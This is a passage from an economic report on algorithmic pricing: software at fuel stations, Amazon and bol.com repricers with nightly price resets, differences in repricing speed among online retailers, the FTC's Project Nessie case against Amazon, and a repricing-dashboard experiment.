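If neighbouring stations bought the same program, their prices might have risen because its supplier designed it to avoid competition between the stations using it. This would be the hub-and-spoke arrangement that the CMA considered the most immediate risk. Harrington points out that a supplier designs a pricing algorithm to make money by selling it, rather than by using it as a retailer would. The supplier also knows that copies of its program will compete against each other.

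In Harrington's mathematical model, such a supplier earns more from a program that charges more when demand is strong and less when it is weak than from one that softens competition. Softer competition would raise stations' profits, but it would not make them pay more for the program. Each station decides independently whether to buy, by comparing its profit with and without the program, and it benefits from high prices at other stations either way. In the model, average prices stay the same however many firms adopt the program that the supplier prefers to offer.

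If the firms agree to adopt the program together, the supplier can act as a cartel manager. The adopters' average price then rises with the share of firms that adopt and is higher than the price non-adopters charge. Harrington proposes this difference as a test for courts that have no record of communication between the firms.

The German results resemble the second case, since margins rose only where all the stations adopted the software. However, in Harrington's model the supplier fixes the pricing rule in advance. Separate programs that learned not to undercut each other could produce the same pattern without an agreement between their owners. The test also requires an authority to know who bought the same program, and the German data do not include this. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any software supplier or fuel brand in their study.

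Assad and colleagues suggested that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly, but Harrington interprets the findings differently. He cites their study as evidence that a supplier's software can harm competition, but writes that nobody has yet documented learning algorithms raising prices through tacit collusion in real markets. The two explanations call for different remedies, because an authority could question a supplier about how it designed its program, while there may be nobody who decided that a learning algorithm should collude.

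### Managers who learned to coordinate

Fuel companies can also learn to coordinate without such software. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied 15 years of petrol prices in Perth, Australia, where stations must announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. BP, one of the leading chains, experimented with the timing of price rises and waited for its rivals to follow. Over about three years, the chains' margins increased as they settled into a common pattern of raising prices sharply on Thursdays and then cutting them by about two cents a day.

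Perth provides useful evidence on how firms arrive at a high price without talking to each other, a question the theory leaves open. A simple calendar and small, regular price cuts were easy for competitors to recognise. BP had to accept some losses while it waited for rivals to follow, which a program that maximises only today's profit would not do.

Assad and colleagues noted that margins in Germany rose about as much as in earlier studies of coordination between petrol stations, including the one in Perth. This makes coordination a plausible explanation for the German result, but it also means that the size of the rise cannot show whether software or managers were responsible. The evidence for software has to come from the timing of the breaks and from comparing markets where one station adopted it with markets where all did.

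An Australian study, *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025), suggests that more information about rivals does not always help firms collude. Price competition weakened after the settlement of a competition case cut off one fuel company from detailed, frequently updated data on its rivals' prices. A company that cannot follow its rivals' every move is in effect committed to its own price, which can lead to higher margins. A rule that deprived only some stations' software of live prices could therefore weaken competition.

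### Sweden, where the software was visible

Friberg did not have to infer which stations used algorithms in his Swedish study, so it avoids the main weakness of the German one. The few stations that used artificial intelligence had somewhat lower margins on average than before, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

The Swedish result is consistent with the German findings. With only a handful of such stations in Sweden, few can have faced a rival with the same technology, and in Germany a lone adopter did not raise margins in its market either. The Swedish result suggests that artificial intelligence doesn't raise margins merely by pricing more cleverly, but it offers little evidence about what would happen if all the stations in a town adopted the technology.

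Swedish fuel companies already followed each other closely without it. Four companies sell about three quarters of the country's fuel. Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis describe how Circle K, the price leader, published its recommended prices online and two of the others, Preem and OKQ8, usually adjusted theirs within an hour. Pump prices then moved towards the new recommendations before drifting down at different speeds in different places. Few drivers looked at the published figures.

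The Swedish authority investigated whether this made coordination easier. In December 2024 it closed the case after the three companies promised to stop publishing recommended prices for private customers. It also decided against a German-style database for the time being. One concern was that live prices would discourage price cuts by letting competitors match them quickly, and that wider use of artificial intelligence could make this worse.

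### Germany's noon rule

Germany kept its price database, but from 1 April 2026 a new law allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. They could still cut prices at any time. The law followed a sharp rise in fuel prices after the Iran war began on 28 February. Stations that broke the rule risked fines of up to €100,000, according to trans.info, a transport news site.

Austria has had a similar rule since 2011. Germany publishes every price, but Austria's public price service shows only the cheaper half of stations, which gives each station a reason to price low enough to appear. Jung and colleagues found that earlier research had reached no clear conclusion about whether the Austrian rule lowered average prices.

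In theory, the German rule could help or hurt drivers. It makes cheap times of day easier to find, and drivers who can wait may put more pressure on stations to lower prices. But it also makes undercutting riskier. A station that cuts its price at 1 p.m. can expect its rival's software to match the cut within minutes. Neither station can raise its price again until noon the next day, so a cut can be punished for up to 23 hours. The law also sets the time when prices rise, which the chains in Perth took years to work out for themselves.

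In an early study, Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. They calculated margins by subtracting taxes and wholesale costs from pump prices, and adjusted for public and school holidays. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The estimates for diesel were 2 to 3 cents, but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

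Prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times, as intended. They were lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon and highest between noon and 4 p.m. Margins rose about a cent less at major-brand stations than at small and independent ones. The increase was largest in southern Germany and weak or absent in the east.

This is weaker evidence than the study of software adoption. The rule took effect everywhere on the same day, so there were no unaffected German stations to compare with, and the war had made wholesale prices unusually volatile. The estimated effect was largest immediately after the change and then shrank. Longer comparisons of pump prices have to allow for a temporary fuel tax cut of about 17 cents a litre, which the governing coalition agreed on 12 April, according to the German government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*.

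Later assessments nevertheless pointed the same way. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, a trade press report on the government's first evaluation, gave a figure of only six or seven price changes and concluded that fuel had probably not become cheaper. In August, Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* reported that just over two thirds of the independent stations in a trade association survey wanted to abolish the rule completely. Hesse's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported that the motoring club ADAC also called for its abolition in September. The club accepted that prices now changed much less often but said that drivers were not paying less. By 23 September the question had reached the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

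## Independent sellers on Amazon and bol.com

Independent sellers on marketplaces can rent pricing software, called a repricer, for as little as €20 a month, and by one estimate about a third of Amazon's sellers use it. When a seller on Amazon turns on a repricer, its price usually falls, and the market price then falls too. Some sellers then add a rule that raises their price at set times to get rivals to raise theirs. That rule eventually raises the market price by about 11% for products with only a few serious sellers. A study of bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, also found that repricers could raise or lower prices.

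### Many sellers on one page

Petrol stations can compete on location, but sellers of the same product on Amazon and bol.com share a single page, so they have little except price and reputation to compete on. In *Why do I sometimes see the same product at different prices* (2026), bol gives customers the example of a wireless speaker that several sellers offer at different prices.

Amazon's product page shows one seller's offer by default, in the Buy Box, and puts the others on a separate page. A customer who clicks the purchase button buys from the seller in the Buy Box. About 82% of Amazon's sales went through the Buy Box in 2014, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016).

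Amazon does not publish the formula it uses to pick the winning seller, so Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the winner from seven facts about each seller. For products with many sellers, the model was right 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for guessing the cheapest seller. Two measures of how far a seller's price was above the lowest one accounted for 69% of the weight in the model, customer feedback and ratings for 19%, and whether the seller was Amazon for 10%. The researchers could not observe delivery times or sales volumes, which may explain part of Amazon's apparent advantage.

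*Steering in One Click*, a study of about 800,000 products in the US, the UK, Germany and France, also found that the winner is often not the cheapest seller. A seller with good feedback can therefore charge slightly more than its rivals, but must stay close to the lowest price.

### What a repricer does

A seller sets up a repricer by choosing which rivals to follow, a floor price, a ceiling price and a rule, such as matching the cheapest rival or undercutting it by one cent. When a rival's price changes, the software calculates a new price and sends it to the marketplace. In 2015 Amazon sent sellers' software almost immediate updates on the 20 lowest offers for a product, but according to its documentation a seller could change a price only once every 20 minutes. Some repricer suppliers have since quoted a limit of 30 changes an hour.

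Amazon's free tools are fairly basic. In 2015, its Match Low Price feature changed a seller's price once and did not update it if the lowest price changed again. Amazon's current free repricer keeps adjusting prices according to fixed rules. Sellers can set price limits and choose rivals by their feedback rating or delivery method.

Paid software offers more options. In October 2021, Calzolari and Hanspach collected information on 185 repricers from 130 firms for their paper *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (2024). Some of these programs can raise a price when rivals run out of stock. Only 84 of the repricers had published fees. Among those priced in euros, the median fee for a small shop was €197 a month and the lowest was €20.

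More than half of the repricers were advertised as using artificial intelligence, and 27% as self-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach could not check these claims and suspected that some were exaggerated. Repricers advertised with either claim cost a large shop, on average, about six times as much as the others.

The economist Leon Musolff examined the settings in leading repricers for Amazon and found them surprisingly uniform. Every supplier offered undercutting, and most also let a seller jump back to its ceiling price when a rival reached its floor. Many sellers who believe they have bought artificial intelligence may therefore be using rule-based algorithms.

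### How many sellers use repricers

Chen and colleagues tried to detect repricers from price data. They recorded offers for 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon's US site every 25 minutes, over 12 weeks in late 2014 and six weeks in the summer of 2015. They then compared each seller's price over time with the lowest rival price, the second-lowest and Amazon's own. A seller counted as algorithmic if its price closely followed one of these (a rank correlation of at least 0.7) and changed at least 20 times.

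By this test, 543 sellers used algorithms. They were only 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those who had changed the price of any product at least 20 times. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 918 if it is lowered to ten price changes. The test also misses a repricer whose rivals rarely change their prices, and it could misclassify a very diligent person who sets prices by hand.

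Chen and colleagues detected algorithmic sellers on 513 products, or 31% of the total. A product counts towards the 31% even if only one of its many sellers used an algorithm. Calzolari and Hanspach cite the study as showing that repricers set roughly 30% of prices on Amazon's US marketplace. Chen and colleagues did not report that, and the claim may come from the 31% figure.

Newer estimates are higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports Zhao and Berman's estimate that around a third of Amazon's sellers use pricing algorithms. On bol.com, more than half of sellers might use them, according to Calzolari and Hanspach, who cite a 2024 study that Hanspach co-wrote. The increase from 2.4% doesn't reliably measure growth because the samples and methods differ. But some growth is very likely, since repricers have become cheap and Amazon offers one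 for free.

Amazon ranks the sellers of each product. In Chen and colleagues' study, algorithmic sellers were more likely than others to win the Buy Box at every rank except the top one. They usually charged the lowest price or slightly more. They also had far more customer feedback, which helps a seller win, so the software may not fully explain their success.

Customers saw less stable prices on products with algorithmic sellers. The Buy Box price never changed for 20% of the products without such sellers, compared with 2% of the products with them. Chen and colleagues did not estimate whether algorithmic sellers raised or lowered prices. In one of their examples, a seller willing to accept $12 charged up to 40% more most of the time, because its software only had to match two other sellers.

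### The book that reached $23 million

A seller's rule can have very different results depending on the rule it meets. The two sellers of *The Making of a Fly* multiplied each other's prices by 1.27059 and 0.9983. Suppose the cheaper seller starts at $100. The other seller's software raises its own price to $127.06, and the cheaper seller's software follows to $126.84. Each full round therefore multiplies the price by:

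1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

After 10 rounds the book costs about $1,080, and after 30 rounds about $125,000. The price reaches its actual peak of $23.7 million after about 52 rounds, which would take less than two months at one round a day, or about 17 hours at one round every 20 minutes. A ceiling of $150 would have stopped the rise in the second round. One seller eventually reset its price to $106.23, according to a blog post by Michael Eisen that the CMA cites.

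The same arithmetic describes a price war. If both sellers had charged 0.9983 times the other's price, each round would have multiplied the price by about 0.997, and a $12 item would have fallen to $9 in about 85 rounds. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall to the price floor if it is below 1. Sellers who want the Buy Box have a strong reason to choose a multiplier below 1, so downward spirals should be much more common than upward ones.

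### What happens when a seller switches on a repricer

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (2026) uses better data than Chen and colleagues had, because a supplier of repricers provided records of when its clients on Amazon switched the software on. The paper follows about 27,000 offers before and after the switch, mostly in 2019 and early 2020. The price changes in the table are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes.

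| Days after switching on | Seller's own price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7% | No change | +6 points |
| 5 | −9% | −1% | +10 points |
| 15 | −13% | −5% | +11 points |
| 30 | −15% | −6% | +10 points |
| 60 | −17% | −10% | +9 points |

On the first day, the repricer lowered the seller's price towards the price already in the Buy Box, so customers saw no difference. The seller, who had been winning the Buy Box about 26% of the time, began to win it more often. Over the next two months the Buy Box price fell too, which suggests that rivals also cut their prices in response. Musolff's main estimates are that the seller's own price fell by 16.93% and the market price by 9.67%.

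The sellers' prices had been steady for two weeks and then dropped on the day they switched on a repricer. Sellers choose when to do this, so something else could have changed at the same time, but few other explanations would account for a drop on that exact day.

It is less clear that repricers increase their users' profits. For the roughly 4,000 offers for which Musolff had sales and cost data, sales and profits declined after the seller switched on the software. These sellers were unusual, since few clients report their costs to the software supplier, and their prices had hardly fallen. Even so, any seller whose rivals can buy the same program risks a price war.

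### How nightly resets draw prices up

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $8 including Amazon's fees. Each has a price floor of $9 and a ceiling of $12, and each undercuts the other by one cent. If each can change its price every 20 minutes, the price falls by six cents an hour. It drops from $12 to $9 in 50 hours and then stays there.

One seller can end the price war by having its software reset the price to $12 at 3 a.m., when hardly anyone is shopping. The other seller's software, still set to undercut by one cent, automatically jumps from $9 to $11.99 without that seller deciding to raise its price. The two then undercut each other again, but the price has only fallen to $10.56 after 24 hours, when the next reset returns it to $12. The average price is now about $11.28.

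Suppliers of repricing software sell price resets as a feature. Informed, a repricer, has a "Smart Price Reset" that raises the price to the ceiling during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". Seller Snap's "Yo-Yo" rule can hold a price at the ceiling for 20 minutes every three hours. In 2017 the OECD described a hypothetical case in which software raises prices at night as a signal to rivals. Musolff's data include a typical offer whose price jumps between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. Chicago time and drops again as the day begins.

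Faster repricing can weaken a nightly reset. If each seller in the example could change its price every two minutes, the price would be back at $9 by 8 a.m., before most customers were awake. Many repricers also let a seller avoid this by resetting whenever the price reaches a chosen level, such as $10.50.

#### The effect on prices

Musolff estimated the effect of resets on products with fewer than six serious competitors. When a seller began resetting, its highest daily price immediately rose by about 13%. The Buy Box price did not change at first, but it was about 3% higher after 30 days and 8% higher after 90. Eventually, rivals' prices and the market price were both 11.4% higher.

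The delay is puzzling because a rival with a simple undercutting program should follow the first reset within minutes. Perhaps many rivals were still setting prices by hand and noticed the change only gradually, or sellers adjusted their settings until the resets worked. A slow rise is also harder to attribute to the resets than a sudden one, since other things can change in three months.

The two effects nearly cancel out. If one seller's repricer lowered the market price by 9.67% and resets later raised it by 11.4%, the price would end up less than 1% above its starting level. Musolff measured the effects on different groups of products, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that resets mainly reversed the savings that repricers had brought customers.

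Resets had weaker and less consistent effects when Musolff included products with more competitors. One reason is that a reset fails if two other sellers are undercutting, because they keep undercutting each other and ignore the seller that raised its price to $12.

Repeated cycles of price rises and cuts were also rare. The published rates imply that at least one seller of a product was cycling only about 2% of the time. Musolff's test for cycling would miss some real cycles, because it required at least four cycles in a row, each with at least seven consecutive price cuts. It would also miss two sellers who match each other's prices, which Musolff thinks could quickly bring both to the monopoly price. Their prices would then be stable and look competitive to anyone who did not know their costs.

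#### Why resetting needs an undercutter

Musolff also built a mathematical model of sellers who choose between an undercutting program and a resetting one. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost. So do two resetters, because each could take every sale by holding its price just below the level at which the other resets. But if an undercutter competes with a resetter, the price cycles and averages the monopoly price.

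The undercutter's low floor helps to keep the cycle going. If a resetter kept its price permanently low to try to win every sale, the undercutter would lower its price too. This resembles the threat of punishment in the theory of tacit collusion, although the undercutter's owner may not have intended it.

If γ is the share of sellers who undercut and the rest reset, a random pair consists of one of each with probability 2γ(1 − γ). The average price across all pairs is then:

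average price = [1 − 2γ(1 − γ)] × cost + 2γ(1 − γ) × monopoly price

The probability is highest, at one half, when the two types are equally common, so with a cost of $8 and a monopoly price of $12, the average price could be at most $10. The model assumes that each product has two sellers and that the cheaper one gets every customer, so it is more useful for explaining how resets work than for predicting Amazon's prices. Under these assumptions, prices could first fall as undercutting spreads and then rise as some sellers switch to resetting.

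### The evidence from bol.com

Wieting and Sapi (2021), in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, analysed more than two months of prices for about 2,800 popular products on bol.com. Without a supplier's records, they had to identify algorithmic sellers from outside. They found that these sellers were more likely to win the Buy Box, as on Amazon, and that their effect on the Buy Box price depended on who else was selling the product.

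| Sellers of the product | Amazon | bol.com |
|---|---|---|
| One | No estimate | Algorithms lower the price |
| A few, or a medium number | Resets raise the price by 11.4% where there are fewer than six serious competitors | Prices are particularly high when two algorithms compete |
| Many | Effect of resets is weaker and unclear | Algorithms lower the Buy Box price |

Wieting and Sapi found several patterns in bol.com prices that economists often associate with collusion. A later version of the study showed that simple rules can produce such patterns, so they are not evidence that the software had learned to collude.

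Wieting and Sapi suggest that algorithms lower the prices of sellers without rivals by correcting mistakes. A manager with thousands of products cannot keep every price up to date, so some stay too high to maximize the seller's profit. In Germany, petrol stations without local rivals did not raise their margins after adopting pricing software either. In both markets, higher prices appeared only where sellers using algorithms had competitors.

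Musolff's study is stronger evidence of cause and effect because it follows the same offers before and after sellers changed their software. The bol.com study covers two months of prices and leaves more room for other explanations, such as sellers being keener to use repricers on products that already have high margins. But the two studies cover different marketplaces and reach similar results. Repricers tend to cause price wars where many sellers compete, and prices are more likely to recover where few do.

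The number of sellers on a page can be a misleading measure of competition. In 2018 Apple and Amazon agreed to restrict independent sellers of Apple products. The number of iPad sellers fell by nearly 90%, yet Li and Shakhgildyan (2026), in *Demand Steering and Market Selection*, found that the sellers' exit alone did not raise prices. Many of those who left were small. Musolff's count of serious competitors is more useful, because a seller who always charges far more than the others doesn't keep them from raising their prices.

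### How the marketplace can change the result

A marketplace decides how strongly the Buy Box rewards a low price. *Algorithmic Assortment Curation* found that more sellers offered a product after a marketplace introduced a Buy Box. Customers got lower prices and better average quality when competition for the Buy Box was intense, but sales also became more concentrated.

On Amazon, a seller can lose more than half of its demand through the Buy Box when a rival cuts its price by 1%, according to Musolff. This is why sellers undercut each other by small amounts. Making the Buy Box less sensitive to small price differences would remove much of the reason to undercut, but it might not help customers. In a version of Musolff's model with less sensitive demand, price cycling stops when the price cuts are very small. The resetting seller then keeps its price near the monopoly level, and the undercutter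 stays just below it.

Amazon also discourages very high prices by excluding offers from the Buy Box if it considers them far too expensive. In principle, this limits how high a reset can go. The German competition authority objected to this control over independent sellers' prices. In February 2026 it gave Amazon nine months to stop or adapt the practice, according to *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a US think tank.

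The design of the repricer also matters. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants used a dashboard modelled on commercial products to write rules for a pricing program. Each program then competed against another participant's for 50 rounds, with the cheaper seller winning the Buy Box. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could choose ready-made strategies, and some could ask a language model for advice.

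Most of these additions raised prices. Participants started at higher prices and chose less aggressive rules. Prices were highest in a group that had a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, and advice from a language model did not raise them further. When language models designed the programs without people, models with reasoning abilities reached substantially higher prices than the human participants, while models without them kept prices low.

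Marketplaces and software suppliers may have reasons to encourage pricing rules that undercut competitors less aggressively. Amazon's commission in most categories was about 15% when Chen and colleagues collected their data. At that rate, it would earn $1.80 on a $12 sale and $1.35 on a $9 sale, although higher prices could send customers elsewhere. An independent software supplier is more likely to keep clients who make good profits.

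The participants could not change their rules during a game. In the earlier experiment by Normann and colleagues, some people could overrule a collusive algorithm. They often did so to undercut their rivals, and prices fell. Sellers on Amazon can also change their rules at any time. But a seller with thousands of products may rarely look at any one of them, so a supplier's default setting could stay in place for months.

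## Large online retailers that reprice at different speeds

Differences in repricing speed can raise prices even when no algorithm learns and no seller punishes another. Among five large US online retailers, the two that could change prices within the hour charged less for the same allergy medicines than the two that repriced once a week. In a simulation, the differences in speed raised the retailers' average prices by about 5% and their profits by about 10%. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of gaining more than $1 billion from software that predicted when rivals would follow a price rise. The trial is due in March 2027.

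### Hourly prices of allergy medicines

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied the online prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They collected prices every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. The paper labels the retailers A to E, but A is almost certainly Amazon, since it was the only one that did not also sell these medicines in shops. The figures in the table come from the paper's October 2021 version.

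| Retailer | When it could change prices | Share of products repriced on an average day | Price of the same product compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | 37% | – |
| B | Any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

On days when Retailer A changed a product's price, it typically did so about five times. Retailers D and E usually left a price alone for a month or more, although they could change it every Sunday.

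Brown and MacKay also tested whether the fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. They compared weeks when D changed a product's price with weeks when it could have but didn't. In the three days after a change at D, A repriced the same product 13% more often than usual and B 34% more often. The extra changes came after D's, not before, which makes a shared cause such as a higher wholesale price a less likely explanation.

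The test counts both price increases and price cuts, so it shows that A and B reacted to D but not that they undercut it. They took two or three days to react, perhaps because their software needed time to collect and process D's prices.

### Why a slow seller charges more

Suppose two shops sell the same medicine, which costs each of them $8, to 100 customers a day. Customers have a favourite shop, but for every $1 difference in price, 25 of them switch to the cheaper one. If the shops set their prices at the same time, each charges $10, sells to 50 customers and earns $100 a day. (The example is Brown and MacKay's, converted into dollars.)

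Now suppose one shop reprices once a week and the other can respond immediately. The fast shop's most profitable price is $5 plus half the slow shop's price. If the slow shop charges $11, the fast shop charges $10.50, and the slow shop earns $112.50 a day from its remaining 37.5 customers.

The slow shop could try to win customers back by cutting its price to $10. If the fast shop stayed at $10.50, the cut would raise the slow shop's profit to $125. But the fast shop would also drop to $10, and the slow shop would earn only $100. The slow shop therefore stays at $11.

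| When the fast shop can respond | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's daily profit | Fast shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, because both reprice at the same time | $10.00 | $10.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Halfway through the week | $10.40 | $10.20 | $108.00 | $121.00 |
| At once | $11.00 | $10.50 | $112.50 | $156.25 |

Both shops gain, and the fast one gains more. The slow shop has little reason to catch up, because if both repriced equally often, they would go back to charging $10. Real retailers may also stay slow for practical reasons, such as old computer systems designed for physical shops.

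This mechanism depends on some customers staying with the more expensive shop. On a marketplace page where several sellers offer the same product, a slow seller that is always undercut may sell almost nothing. That may help explain why prices fell when independent sellers on Amazon turned on repricers.

The model does not fit German petrol stations well either. It predicts higher prices when one of two rivals becomes faster, but the German stations' margins rose only when both rivals adopted pricing software. Brown and MacKay suggest that those stations were colluding or that both had committed to rules that responded to each other's prices.

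### How much difference speed makes

To estimate the effect on the five retailers, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of customer demand to their prices and market shares. They estimated the shares from Google searches. They then calculated what each retailer would charge if all five set prices at the same time. The table gives prices as multiples of the wholesale cost.

| Retailer | Price if all reprice together | Price with different speeds | Change in price | Change in profit |
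|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.77 | 1.85 | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| B | 1.81 | 2.00 | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| C | 1.92 | 2.02 | +5.1% | +11.1% |
| D | 2.33 | 2.37 | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| E | 2.41 | 2.45 | +1.7% | +3.8% |

On average, differences in speed raised prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%. If the same effect applied to everything the five retailers sold online in personal care, a category worth about $6 billion a year, customers would lose about $300 million a year.

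The simulation also suggests that D and E were so much more expensive than A because their customers were less willing to switch, not because of repricing speed. If all five retailers repriced together, E would still charge 36% more than A, compared with 32% at their actual speeds. Speed matters more for the gap between A and B, which would be 2% if all five repriced together and is 8% at their actual speeds.

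Shipping costs probably don't explain the gap. Brown and MacKay compared packs that differed only in the number of tablets, such as 30 and 60 in the same bottle, to find the part of the price that did not depend on quantity. That part, which would include shipping, was about $5 and similar at A and D.

The 5% estimate depends on the assumption that fast retailers respond before their slower rivals have sold much. The delay of two or three days weakens this assumption, though only slightly if retailer D's prices usually lasted for weeks. No one observed the same retailers before and after a change in repricing speed, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the studies of petrol stations and Amazon sellers that tracked prices over time.

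Brown and MacKay also simulated mergers between C and each of the other retailers. The merged firm's prices rose by an average of 10.9% when retailers repriced at different speeds, compared with 5.6% when they all repriced together.

### When both sellers follow each other

Prices can rise further if both shops use software that responds to the other's price. In the example, the two shops would earn the most in total if both charged $11, which would bring each of them $150 a day. A simple rule can keep them there:

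price = $11 − one third of the amount by which the rival's price is below $11

If one shop abandons the rule and charges $10, the other's software lowers its price to about $10.67. The first shop attracts more customers, but its profit falls from $150 to about $133. Neither shop can gain by changing its own price or rule while the other keeps its rule. The software needs no memory of past prices and never starts a price war.

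A rule that matches the other shop's price would not work as well in this model. The other shop would charge $11, but the matching shop could then earn more by dropping the rule and charging $10.50.

Many other prices are possible, each supported by a different rule, as in the theory of tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay expect higher prices to be more common because prices below $10 would require a shop to lower its price when its rival raised its own. When they simulated sellers that adjusted their rules by trial and error, prices also tended to end up higher.

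### Amazon's Project Nessie

A retailer can also profit by raising its price first if it knows which rivals will follow. In its September 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Amazon had software to do this, code-named Project Nessie. According to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, the FTC described a "secret algorithm" that identified products on which it predicted other online stores would follow Amazon's price increases. The FTC put the gain at more than $1 billion, which Cord Cutters News reported as extra profit.

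The two shops show why such predictions would be valuable. Suppose both charge $10 and the fast shop raises its price to $11. If its rival stays at $10, the fast shop's profit falls from $100 to $75 a day. If the rival follows to $10.50, its profit rises to $112.50. Raising prices on random products would increase average profit only if the rival followed more than two thirds of the time, so it helps to choose products where the rival is likely to follow. Speed also limits losses, since a shop that reverses a failed increase within an hour loses about $1 instead of the $25 it would lose in a day.

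In December 2023 Amazon asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anti-competitive conduct and had not identified any harm to customers. Amazon also said publicly that year that it had used Nessie to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and had scrapped the project years earlier because it did not work as intended.

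These accounts partly overlap, because software that ends a price war also raises prices. The main question is what customers would have paid without the software.

Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed in autumn 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. In March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims over what Law360 called a "price hike project", apparently Nessie.

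As of December 2026, no court had decided whether Nessie raised prices as the FTC alleges. The trial has been postponed from October 2026 to 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*), and Judge Chun will decide the case without a jury. Both sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November, with final replies due on 23 December (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*).

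The March trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep it after a California judge called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic. The FTC case covers much more than Nessie. The FTC and the states claim that Amazon's pricing rules for independent sellers cost American shoppers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customer trust.

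### Fixed rules in a laboratory

In Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment with a repricing dashboard, the researchers could see every rule that participants wrote. They analysed data from 966 people who took part online in December 2025. Participants played five games of 50 rounds in fixed pairs.

In each round, one customer bought from the cheaper seller. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, supplying the product cost nothing, and the two programs took turns changing their prices. Before each game, participants chose a starting price and two rules, one for when they held the Buy Box and one for when they had lost it. A rule could keep the current price, set a fixed price, or set a price above or below either seller's current price.

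The researchers randomly assigned pairs to six versions of the dashboard. Tit for tat here means matching the rival's price after losing the Buy Box.

| Version of the dashboard | Average market price | Share of programs using tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.43 | 8% |
| Advice from a language model | 3.52 | 7% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12% |
| Warning and advice from a language model | 4.15 | 7% |
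| Warning and a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 | 23% |
| Warning and one-click tit for tat, with a suggested starting price of 10 | 5.28 | 40% |

If both sellers charge 10, each can expect to earn 5 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 9 in the next round. If its rival then matches the cut, each can expect only 4.5 per round. Losing 0.5 per round cancels the extra 4 from the cut after eight more rounds, so a single cut early in the game lowers the seller's expected total earnings.

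Much of the price rise came from both sellers seeing the same suggestion. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested the programs that people had written for their first game against programs written with the basic dashboard. In these matchups, one-click tit for tat raised the average price by 0.63, compared with 1.85 in the original games. A software supplier that serves most sellers in a market could therefore affect prices more than one with a few scattered clients.

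The experiment is good evidence that fixed rules can raise prices and that a dashboard's design influences which rules people choose. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in real shops because each market had only two sellers, the customer would pay any price up to 10, and participants could not rewrite a rule during a game.

### Whether to call it tacit collusion

Brown and MacKay do not consider the effect of different speeds to be collusion. In the example, the fast shop charges $10 because that is its most profitable response, not to punish the slow shop. The slow shop would choose $11 even if it cared only about this week's profit, whereas the standard condition for tacit collusion requires firms to value future profits. The fast shop also earns more than the $150 it would make if both shops charged $11, so it has no reason to join a cartel on equal terms.

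MacKay and Brown wrote in a letter to the CMA that A "has simply outmaneuvered its slower rivals", which may give up competing on price. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, likewise treat this as a separate kind of harm in competitive markets. They imagine a shopper who finds the same pack of Allegra for $17, $14 and $13. The shopper buys the $13 pack and assumes that price is competitive, but all three may be too high.

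This is arguably tacit collusion, since the slow shop keeps its price high because it expects its faster rival to answer any cut with another. It resembles the predictable agent scenario, which the CMA described in 2018 as a possible route to tacit coordination.

Under the usual definition of collusion, Brown and MacKay have the better argument about sellers that reprice at different speeds, because a rival's ordinary best response is not a punishment. Their argument is less convincing when both sellers use rules that keep the price at $11. Each shop could briefly earn more by charging $10.50, but doesn't because the other's software would respond. Brown and MacKay still call this competitive, since the rules don't depend on past prices and respond only mildly to cuts. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe similar restraint in their experiment as collusive.

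The FTC's description of Nessie does not settle the question for Amazon, because the answer depends on why rivals followed Amazon's price increases. A rival might have raised its price because that was its most profitable response to Amazon's higher price, or because it expected Amazon to match any lower price. The price changes could look the same in both cases.

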